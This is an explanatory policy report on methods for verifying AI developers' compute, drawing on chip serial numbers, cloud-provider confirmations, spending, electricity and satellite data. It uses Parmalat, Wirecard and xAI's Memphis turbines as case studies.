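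For custom chips, Epoch AI has assigned the whole supply to the company that designed them, so all TPUs went to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. This worked through 2025, but Anthropic has since placed \$21 billion of orders to buy TPUs directly. Epoch AI expects these orders to make up 10% to 20% of TPU production in 2026, so still assigning every TPU to Google would overstate Google's fleet and understate Anthropic's.

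### Sellers' records and serial numbers

Checkers with legal access to private records could avoid much of this estimation. Avellar and Grunewald describe suitable checks for finding out whether chips sold abroad have stayed where US export controls allow them to be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs the controls, or an accredited auditor would choose a random sample of exported chips and trace each one through its paperwork, including the purchase order, the invoice, the carrier's shipping documents and the data center's intake log. The quantities, companies and destinations should match throughout. The paper rates this check as having low effectiveness on its own, because companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership structures.

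It rates site inspections as highly effective. Inspectors would read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the company's inventory. Since people can forge serial numbers, a stronger test is to verify a working chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key. A 2026 US indictment involving the server maker Super Micro alleges that smugglers set up dummy servers for an inspection, which is a good reason to test that equipment works.

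Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS would keep a registry of serial numbers and owners, pick a few chips at random and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This should not disrupt data centers much, since they already replace failed chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, about 0.45% a year needed replacing.

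The same methods could check the size of a developer's fleet, but export inspectors mainly look for listed chips that are missing from the site, whereas a developer hiding chips would leave them off the list. Return requests based on the developer's register would never find those chips, so the checker would have to start from the sellers' serial numbers, as in the earlier example with delivery records. On site visits, the checker could also choose racks at random and look up the chips inside. If a developer had a reason to exaggerate its fleet, the checker could compare serial numbers across sites to find chips that had been counted twice.

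Export records would not be enough because they don't cover chips that a US company buys and installs in the US. Developers would need to keep inventories by serial number, and sellers would need to report those serial numbers separately. The inventory requirement has some precedent, since BIS already makes data centers in one of its export programmes keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The reporting requirement would have to cover server makers and resellers as well as chip designers, because Nvidia may know which server maker received a chip but not who finally bought it.

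## Asking cloud providers and using their bills

A developer that rents its chips barely appears in chip sellers' records, but its cloud provider has records of the machines it assigned, the hours they were used and the amount it billed. A checker can ask the provider for those figures in writing, or can estimate the compute from what the developer spent. Asking should give much better evidence, but the provider has to cooperate, and the developer will usually have to allow it. Outside analysts have so far had to work from spending.

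### Getting an answer from a third party

Auditors use external confirmation mostly for bank balances and money that customers owe. In the US, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets the rules for fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. ISA 505 is the international equivalent. Under both, the auditor decides what to ask and whom, and exchanges requests and replies directly with them. The company under audit can authorise its bank to answer, but it shouldn't handle the requests or replies, because it could change them.

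The respondent has to know the answer and should have no strong reason to give a false one. AS 2310 requires auditors to consider any known source of possible bias, such as a cloud provider's stake in the developer it serves, when choosing whom to ask. If a letter asks a provider to agree that it supplied 200,000 chips, someone might sign it without checking. The PCAOB notes that a blank form, on which the respondent fills in the figure, may give more reliable evidence, although fewer people may reply because it takes more effort. A negative confirmation, which asks for a reply only if the respondent disagrees, gives much weaker evidence because silence could mean that the respondent agrees or that nobody opened the letter.

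If nobody answers, the auditor follows up and then looks for other evidence, such as contracts, invoices and payments. Auditors can sometimes skip that search for small items by treating them as entirely wrong and seeing whether their conclusion would change. Suppose a developer reports 500,000 rented chips, including 10,000 from a provider that never replies. Removing all 10,000 lowers the total by 2%, which might not matter. But this shortcut only deals with overstatement. If the checker suspects the developer of hiding compute, the provider might have supplied 60,000 chips instead of the reported 10,000, so the checker would have to keep pursuing it.

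Management may also refuse to let the auditor ask a third party for confirmation. According to *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, the auditor must then ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid, reconsider the risk of fraud and carry out other tests. A sensitive legal dispute might be a good reason. An AI developer would probably cite trade secrets, which is a plausible worry but would apply to every provider it uses. A regulator that wanted confirmations would therefore need the power to require answers.

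### How confirmation failed at Parmalat and Wirecard

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, claimed that at the end of 2002 it had €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America, in the name of Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary. The account did not exist. According to *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's summary of its complaint, Bonlat's auditors had approved its financial statements based on a forged confirmation.

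The auditor, Grant Thornton, had prepared a request to the bank but probably did not control how it was sent. American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* reported that it was unclear whether the auditor sent the request or let the Parmalat unit mail it. According to an account on Viswanath's Pace University web page, Grant Thornton apparently relied on Parmalat's internal mail. Three months later, a reply arrived on Bank of America stationery, with a list of three accounts and a real employee's signature. The employee said she had never signed it, and the bank said it had never received the request.

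The forgery came to light in December 2003, after Italy's market regulator pressed Grant Thornton to ask the bank about the account. Once the question reached the right people, they answered it easily, in what Storelli describes in *Corporate Governance Failures* as a three-line fax.

The auditor of Wirecard, a German payments company, got a genuine reply, but from the wrong party. Wirecard claimed that a trustee held large sums for it at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. From 2016 to 2018 the auditor, EY, relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of checking with the bank, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that EY has said Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard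 nor the trustee had ever had such an account there, according to Fortune (2020). Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after revealing that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

An EY auditor later testified that relying on trustees complied with the auditing rules, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard 'criminals' duped us, says EY auditor*. If so, rules for checking compute should be stricter about who may confirm a developer's figures. The company that operates the data center is the equivalent of the bank, and a broker or reseller would be in much the same position as Wirecard's trustee.

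### What a request should ask

A request to a cloud provider could contain these questions, with blanks for the answers:

1. Which types of AI chip did you supply to the developer and its affiliates this year, and how many of each did they have at the end of each month?
2. For each type, how many chip-hours did they reserve, how many did you bill, and how many did they use?
3. At which sites did the chips run, and on what dates did each block of capacity start and end?
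4. Which of these chips did you rent from another company, and from whom?
5. Did you supply compute to the developer through a reseller or any other intermediary? If so, how much, and through whom?
6. Did you run the developer's models for your own customers? If so, how many chip-hours did this take?
7. Do you have any other agreement with the developer, written or oral, that gives it compute outside the main contract, including compute that is free, that it will pay for later, or that it pays for with something other than money?

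The checker could use the monthly counts and dates to find cut-off errors, and the site list to compare the provider's answer with electricity data. The question about rented chips helps prevent double counting. If a developer rents from one provider, which rents from another, both providers might truthfully list the same 50,000 chips. AS 2310 already tells auditors to consider asking about side agreements when a complex or unusual transaction carries a significant risk. In a compute deal, such an agreement might let a developer use a provider's idle chips at night without a charge appearing on a bill.

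To find providers that the developer has left off its list, a checker could write to every large provider, including those the developer says it doesn't use. The checker could also add up the providers' bills and compare the total with the cloud spending in the developer's audited accounts. If the accounts show \$5 billion and the bills come to \$4.5 billion, the developer has paid someone else \$500 million, enough to rent about 28,500 H100e for a year at \$2 an hour each.

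### The records providers already keep

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers keep records on customers with enough compute to build the most advanced models, and check what those customers report. For example, if a developer told its provider that it had trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider would compare this with the developer's actual usage and flag any inconsistency for investigation. The paper used a 2023 US executive order on AI as its case study, because the order required developers to report large training runs but didn't specify how to verify the reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

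Much of the proposal would use data that providers collect anyway. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several more:

| Record | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware requested and hours used | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power and network traffic of a cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but probably with slower results |
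| Activity of the chips in each machine | Some do | Yes, but probably with slower results |
| The customer's code and data | No | Not applicable |

A provider can estimate compute from these records in two ways. A theoretical estimate multiplies the chips' rated speed by the time the customer had them and an assumed utilisation. It needs only billing data, but is mainly useful for setting an upper limit, because chips may sit idle. An empirical estimate uses measurements, such as the number of instructions each chip has executed or the rate at which it reads from memory. This is more precise, but the provider may need special software, and its terms of service would have to explain what data it collects.

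### The compute provisioning audit

Avellar and Grunewald turn this kind of accounting into what they call a compute provisioning audit. For each customer, the provider would calculate:

$$\text{compute (FLOP)} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 90 days. The chips are active 80% of the time, or about 6.2 million seconds, and reach 35% of their rated 8-bit speed while active. The total is:

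$$(2 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.35 \times (6.2 \times 10^{6}) \times 50{,}000 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

If the provider can't measure utilisation, the paper's method would let it estimate compute from billed chip-hours and a default utilisation, or from power consumption. In the example, the customer would be billed for 108 million chip-hours. Applying a default of 30% to all of those hours gives $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is very close, but a default of 20% gives $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ and 40% gives $3.1 \times 10^{26}$. A bill can therefore give the number of chip-hours almost exactly and still leave the FLOP total uncertain by a factor of two. This is a good reason for developers to report chip-hours as well as FLOP.

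In the audit, the provider gathers its allocation logs and usage records, applies the formula, adds up each customer's jobs, and checks the sum against the hours it billed. Twice a year, it reports the totals to BIS, the US export control agency, or to an accredited auditor. The audit is meant for limits on how much compute foreign providers could sell to certain customers. No such limits existed when the paper came out, and as of July 2026 US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access.

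Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as novel and its effectiveness as medium. They suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could otherwise spread its work across several providers so that none saw the total. Providers could also falsify their records. The method is much weaker for a company like Google, which supplies most of its own compute. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company couldn't escape them by not calling itself a customer. But a report from Google's cloud division on Google's AI lab would not count as external confirmation.

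### Turning spending into capacity

Without the provider's records, an analyst can still divide what a developer spends by what compute costs:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{annual spending rate}}{\text{price per H100e-hour} \times 8{,}760}$$

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 from press reports that Anthropic had spent \$2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and \$6.8 billion in 2025.

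Neither total can go straight into the formula, because Anthropic was growing quickly and its spending rate on December 31 was well above the average for 2024. If spending grew smoothly by a factor of 2.7 a year, the rate at the end of 2024 was:

$$\frac{\$2.5 \text{ billion} \times \ln 2.7}{1 - 1/2.7} \approx \$4 \text{ billion a year}$$

Epoch AI thinks that more of the growth probably came late in 2025, which would make the rate at the start of that year lower, and uses a central figure of \$3.58 billion. One-year rentals of an H100 had fallen from about \$3 an hour in 2023 to a little over \$2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, so Epoch AI assumes \$1.95:

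$$\frac{\$3.58 \text{ billion}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

The 90% range is 145,000 to 298,000. Using the 2024 total of \$2.5 billion instead would have given about 146,000, which is closer to Anthropic's average capacity that year than to its capacity at the end of the year.

The price per chip-hour is hard to determine. The same spending buys about 272,000 H100e at \$1.50 an hour but only 163,000 at \$2.50. Reported "compute spending" may also include storage and other services, which would raise the effective price.

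Old prices can mislead. SpaceX has agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips from October 2026 for \$920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes that these are Nvidia Blackwell chips, equal to about 280,000 H100e, so Google would be paying about \$4.50 per H100e-hour. An analyst who knew only the payments and used the older price of \$1.95 would estimate about 646,000 H100e, 2.3 times as many. A checker should therefore use prices from the developer's own contracts wherever possible.

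Epoch AI has tested the method on OpenAI, which has disclosed how much power its computing uses. For the end of 2025, the estimate is 1.64 million H100e from reported spending and 1.74 million from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Spending and power estimates also match poorly for Anthropic in 2025. The close match for OpenAI in 2025 is encouraging, but the spending estimate has a 90% range of 1.14 to 2.41 million, so OpenAI could have misstated its fleet by several hundred thousand H100e and still been within that range.

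### Using a supplier's filing to limit a customer's spending

Public companies in the US often disclose how much of their revenue comes from their largest customers. These disclosures rarely reveal what a smaller customer spent, but they can show that it spent less than a certain amount.

In September 2025 the press reported that Meta would rent compute from CoreWeave for \$14.2 billion through the end of 2031, or about \$2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's chief executive said the capacity would come online in 2026, and Epoch AI wanted to know how much of it was already running early that year. In the first quarter of 2026 CoreWeave had about \$2 billion of revenue. One customer accounted for 45%, another for 20%, and nobody else for more than 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two large customers were Microsoft and OpenAI, partly because the largest had also dominated CoreWeave's 2025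 revenue and Microsoft was known to be its main customer. That leaves Meta with at most 10%:

$$\$2 \text{ billion} \times 4 \times 0.10 = \$800 \text{ million a year}$$

Meta was therefore using at most about a third of the contract. At the \$1.20 to \$1.50 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's contracts, \$800 million would rent between 61,000 and 76,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had about a million H100e in total at the end of 2025, so renting from CoreWeave could have added little.

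The inference is sound if Epoch AI has identified the two customers correctly, but the limit applies to Meta's average spending over the quarter. If Meta's spending started at zero in January and grew steadily, its rate at the end of March could have been twice the average, or up to \$1.6 billion a year. The filing also covers only CoreWeave, and Meta had signed or reportedly signed deals with Google, Oracle and Nebius.

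A buyer's own filing can also set an upper limit on its cloud spending. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, disclosed that its AI segment spent \$1.176 billion on research and development in 2024. That figure includes salaries, data, the cost of xAI's own chips and research at the social network X, so xAI must have spent less than that on cloud compute for research. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's total cloud spending was \$300 million to \$1 billion a year at the end of 2024.

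### Models that run on a partner's cloud

Customers can use OpenAI's models through OpenAI or Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic's through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. When a customer goes through a partner, it is debatable whether the compute should count as the developer's. The revenue comes from use of the developer's model, but the developer may not control the chips and so may be unable to move them to research. According to Epoch AI, including or excluding this compute can change estimates of a developer's total by around 10% to 25%.

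The two companies have also accounted for sales through partners differently. Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales, pays for the compute and records the partners' share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows each company's practice, so its Anthropic estimate includes the compute used for partner sales and its OpenAI estimate probably leaves it out. The compute Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models may have been up to a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

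Epoch AI estimates that partner-hosted compute was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. The estimate starts from a report that Anthropic paid its partners \$360 million that year, about half of the gross profit on partner-hosted sales. If the gross margin was 40%, those sales were \$1.8 billion and cost about \$1.1 billion to serve. If all of that cost was compute, it made up 16% of Anthropic's \$6.8 billion compute bill. With a margin of 80%, the sales were \$900 million and the compute cost \$180 million, less than 3% of the bill. The 10% figure is reasonable, but the evidence is also consistent with a much lower one.

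Financial records may not show all the compute used to run a developer's models. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from serving OpenAI's models. If OpenAI neither pays for the compute Microsoft uses to serve them nor earns anything from it, a checker would not find that compute in OpenAI's bills or income, and only Microsoft could confirm the amount.

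The definition could also affect whether a developer had broken a rule. Suppose a developer controls a million chips and uses 650,000 to serve customers and 350,000 for research, while a partner uses another 250,000 to serve the developer's models. The AI Futures Project has proposed that at least 70% of compute should serve external customers. The developer would fail with 65% if the partner's chips didn't count and pass with 72% if they did, although it would be doing the same amount of research. Developers could avoid this ambiguity by reporting partner-hosted compute separately, and the checker could then ask the partner to confirm the figure.

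## Estimating compute from electricity and satellite images

Every AI chip needs electricity, whether the developer owns or rents it. A checker can therefore use power data to look for chips that are missing from purchase records and cloud bills. But converting megawatts to H100e requires several assumptions, and an outsider often knows only how much power a site could draw, not how much it used.

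### From power to compute

The earlier example worked back from a meter reading to a number of chips. Multiplying by the chips' relative speed then gives H100e:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{facility power}}{\text{PUE} \times \text{IT power per chip}} \times \text{speed relative to an H100}$$

An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the server, which gives about 1,453 watts of IT power per chip.

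Suppose a facility can draw 200 megawatts and has a PUE of 1.25, leaving 160 megawatts of IT power. The compute it can support depends heavily on the type of chip:

| Chip | IT power per chip | Number of chips | Speed relative to an H100 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 110,000 | 1.00 | 110,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 184,000 | 0.66 | 121,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 77,000 | 2.53 | 194,000 |

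The same building provides 76% more compute with GB200s than with H100s, so a checker should get the chip types from purchase records or the cloud provider if possible. When the chip types are unknown, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that the owner installed the chips it was acquiring about three months earlier.

Chip names can also cause large errors. Nvidia uses "GB200" for a unit containing two graphics chips, but people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 individual chips. Someone who counted them as two-chip units would double the estimate.

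### Capacity and energy used

A site's capacity is the most power it can draw, while its metered energy is the energy it used over a period. Satellite images and building permits mostly show capacity. According to Epoch AI, average consumption at big AI data centers is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

At full power, the 200-megawatt facility would use 144,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days. If the meter shows 72,000, the site ran at half its capacity on average. The developer might have installed only half the chips, or run all of them at low power. The meter reading alone can't show which happened, but either would contradict a report that a full building of chips ran at full power all month.

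Energy calculations also need an average PUE, not the peak PUE used for capacity. Epoch AI converts capacity using a peak PUE, which allows for hot days when cooling needs the most power. Its default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. Google's average PUE across its data centers in 2025 was 1.09. A checker who divided a year of Google's metered energy by 1.2 would underestimate the energy used by its computing equipment by about 9%.

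Electricity use, even when measured perfectly, is a better check on reported chip-hours than on reported FLOP, because chips draw power while waiting for data and better software can get more arithmetic from the same energy.

### The estimate for OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it had used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later, and estimated that it would reach 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's figures into H100 equivalents (H100e).

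It began by adjusting the 1,900 megawatts for three uncertainties. OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest 100 megawatts, so the true figure could be up to 50 higher or lower. OpenAI also didn't say whether it meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance to IT power, and otherwise divides by a PUE of roughly 1.1 to 1.7. Finally, it allows for OpenAI's own figure being somewhat wrong, more likely too low than too high. The central adjustments for the last two are 0.99 and 1.04:

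$$1{,}900 \times 0.99 \times 1.04 \approx 1{,}950 \text{ megawatts}$$

The 90% range is 1,441 to 2,291 megawatts.

To estimate which chips used this power, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales, because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts. It then divides the added power among the chip types in proportion to each type's total draw. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, Epoch AI would assign 60% of the added power to the 1,500-watt chip.

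By the end of 2025, the model has about 1.48 Hopper chips for every newer Blackwell chip. Using the figures for the H100 and GB200, that gives:

$$\frac{1.48 \times 1.00 + 2.53}{1.48 \times 1{,}453 + 2{,}090} \approx 0.000945 \text{ H100e per watt}$$

At 945 H100e per megawatt, 1,950 megawatts would support about 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its central estimate is probably lower because it includes some older A100 chips, which do much less arithmetic per watt.

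The estimate could depend most on what OpenAI meant by "1.9 gigawatts". If it meant facility power, the estimate falls to just over a million H100e. Epoch AI considers this surprisingly low, and its estimate from OpenAI's spending is much closer to the higher figure.

The delay between Nvidia selling a chip and OpenAI using it is another large source of error. A longer delay means fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Blackwells, so each megawatt supported less compute. Uncertainty about the delay alone can move the result anywhere from about 17% below the central estimate to 16% above it. The allowance for equipment outside the servers matters about as much. Epoch AI's range for it is 0% to 35%, and using 35% instead of 14% would reduce the estimated number of chips by about 16%.

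For companies that use several kinds of chips, the mix adds uncertainty, though perhaps not much. In Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, raising Trainium2's share of the fleet's power from 20% to 80% lowered estimated compute by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

OpenAI's disclosure was unusual, so anyone checking a developer's figure needs power data from another source. Analysts can get some of it from satellite images of the buildings. Large AI data centers produce so much heat that most have rows of cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls. They also usually have backup generators and a substation, which help analysts distinguish them from warehouses.

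Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment in satellite images, counts the units and measures their fans. It then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard rate is three gallons a minute per cooling-tower ton, and each ton removes 4,396 watts of heat, so this flow corresponds to a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

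Few estimates of cooling capacity from satellite images will be precise. A cooling unit removes more heat when its fans push more air through it, and a satellite image doesn't show how fast the fans are designed to run. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's researchers cautioned that fan speed could change a capacity estimate by as much as a factor of two, so a building estimated at 200 megawatts could have a cooling capacity of anywhere from 100 to 400 megawatts.

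In practice the errors have been smaller. The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, such as estimates based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the comparison probably makes the model look more accurate than it would be at a new site. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

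Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, so its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centers, which can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

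### Permits and construction stages

Local permits can fill some of these gaps. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air quality permit, which may list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak. Epoch AI warns that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less, so relying on generators alone could underestimate these sites' peak power. Permits also describe plans, which may change before construction.

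Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, using sources such as company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Their agreement is useful, but some of the sources were the companies' own statements.

Repeated images can help analysts date a site's growth by showing land clearing, foundations, steel frames, roofs and finally cooling and power equipment. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel is ten metres across, are good enough for the early stages. Identifying equipment requires pixels of 50 centimetres or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and the small fans on air-cooled chillers may need pixels smaller than 30 centimetres.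 Recent images this sharp can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

The dates of satellite images help find cut-off errors, in which a report counts capacity in the wrong period. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the IT power of xAI's second Memphis data center as 239 megawatts in January 2026, 490 in early April and 946 in mid-June. If capacity rose only on the dates of the images, it averaged about 400 megawatts over the first half of the year. A report that applied the June figure to all six months would overstate the site's average capacity by a factor of 2.4.

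The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes outside. However, Epoch AI's *satellite explorer* lists a Huawei building in Inner Mongolia as operational partly because coloured smears in the image suggested that its cooling fans were turning. Thermal satellites may also help, and one launched in March 2026 has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

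### How many sites the lists cover

Epoch AI's 2025 list of AI supercomputers, which relied mainly on company statements and press reports, covered only about 10% to 20% of capacity. Epoch AI has since built a separate list of data centers using satellite images and permits. At its launch in November 2025, this list covered 13 US sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI reports that the list now covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power.

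Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that the list covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. This is a big improvement, but a developer could still have a lot of compute at unlisted sites. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 megawatts, and these are harder to find because they may look like ordinary commercial buildings.

Even when a site is on the list, outsiders may not know who uses it. Cloud providers often keep their deals with AI developers secret, and several customers can share one building. The best way to find out would be to send the cloud provider a confirmation request.

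A partial list of sites can still show that a reported total is too low. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had reported a total of 400,000 for that date, this one site would have been enough reason to investigate. The list couldn't test a report of 2 million in the same way, because the rest of the compute might be at sites nobody had found.

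### The Memphis turbines and other disputed claims

Outside measurements have already contradicted statements by some data center operators or people speaking for them. The best-known case concerns the gas turbines that powered Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis.

In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposed the turbines at xAI's Memphis site, published aerial photographs showing 35 of them there. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the city's mayor, speaking for xAI, then said only 15 were running. SELC arranged another flight, with a thermal camera, and the images showed more than 30 running. The Guardian counted 33 turbines giving off heat, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

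xAI did not respond to a request for comment from the property news site Bisnow, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry*. A defence of the turbines in a webinar, which Willison quotes, was that temporary sources could operate for up to 364 days without an air permit. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* said that xAI was removing turbines now that it had grid power, and would keep about half of the operating ones until a second substation was ready. None of this explains why twice as many turbines were hot as the mayor had said were running.

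SELC was campaigning against xAI, but anyone could count the hot turbines in its images, so the evidence doesn't depend much on trusting the group. The images are less clear evidence of compute. The 35 turbines had a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, according to World Energy, or about 12 megawatts each. At full output, the difference between 15 and 33 turbines would be about 217 megawatts, which could power around 107,000 H100s at a PUE of 1.4. But turbines differ in size and can run at part load, so the true difference could have been much smaller.

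On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that xAI's second site, Colossus 2, was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The advertised 550,000 Blackwell chips would need about 1,150 megawatts of IT power if they all drew as much as GB200s.

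Later filings by xAI's owner, SpaceX, support Epoch AI's analysis. They describe a first cluster at Colossus 2 of about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts, followed by a second of similar size. Epoch AI believes, based on its images, that only the first was running in January. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, which includes results up to March 2026, put the two Colossus sites at about one gigawatt combined. The outside evidence was good enough to reject a claim too high by a factor of three or more, but would have been much less useful against one only 20% too high.

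Construction claims can also be premature. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists concluded that the steel was only nearing completion around August. The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

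### What utilities and regulators can provide

Electricity utilities have much better data than satellite analysts. Utilities know how much energy each customer used, the highest power it drew and how much it is entitled to draw. For large customers, they usually have at least hourly readings. Grid operators receive requests to connect large new sites and forecast how much power those sites will need. Energy regulators mostly collect figures for utilities, regions and power plants, while air quality regulators have records of generators and turbines.

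Only some data on electricity use is public. Utilities generally keep an individual customer's energy use confidential unless the customer agrees to release it or the law requires disclosure. In the European Union, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power demand have had to report their energy use since 2024, but the EU designed its public database to show totals rather than individual sites. In the US, the grid operator MISO has published announcements of large new loads, many of them data centers. Epoch AI uses these announcements as evidence of planned capacity.

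Regulators' records can reveal more than a company's public statements. In July 2026, Reuters reported, based on communications between xAI and regulators, that the company had installed 59 gas turbines for Colossus 2 without federal clean air permits (*Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026), this was twice the number xAI had admitted to.

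A checker could ask a utility to confirm each site's monthly energy use and peak demand, with the account holder's permission. The account may belong to a cloud provider or landlord rather than the developer, so the developer's consent may not be enough. The request should cover every meter at the site, and the checker should ask which other companies share the building.

A utility's figure can also leave out power that the site generates itself. Memphis's utility said in May 2025 that it was supplying xAI with 150 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists. With a PUE of 1.4, that would run about 74,000 H100s at full power. By then Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100s and similar chips, according to xAI's statements and Epoch AI's timeline. To test a report from a site like this, a checker would also need electricity meter readings from the site's gas turbines or records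 of the gas they burned.

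## Checking the compute reported for a single model

Chip purchases and electricity readings cover a whole fleet or site rather than one model. The EU AI Act already requires developers to document the compute used to train a model. A checker can estimate that figure by counting the arithmetic that training requires or by working out how much arithmetic the chips did.

### Two estimates of the same training run

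A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Each prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

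The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their active time, rated speed and utilisation, using the formula from the compute provisioning audit.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, to allow both calculations. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

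Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours, or about $1.11 \times 10^{11}$ chip-seconds, and a utilisation of 38% to 43% of the H100's 16-bit speed. At 40%, the hardware estimate is:

$$(1.11 \times 10^{11}) \times (9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

The second estimate is about 16% higher. Lost time could explain most of the gap, since Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period of training. If the chips did useful work for only 90% of the hours, the estimate falls to about $4.0 \times 10^{25}$. The hours may also include later stages of training that the token count leaves out.

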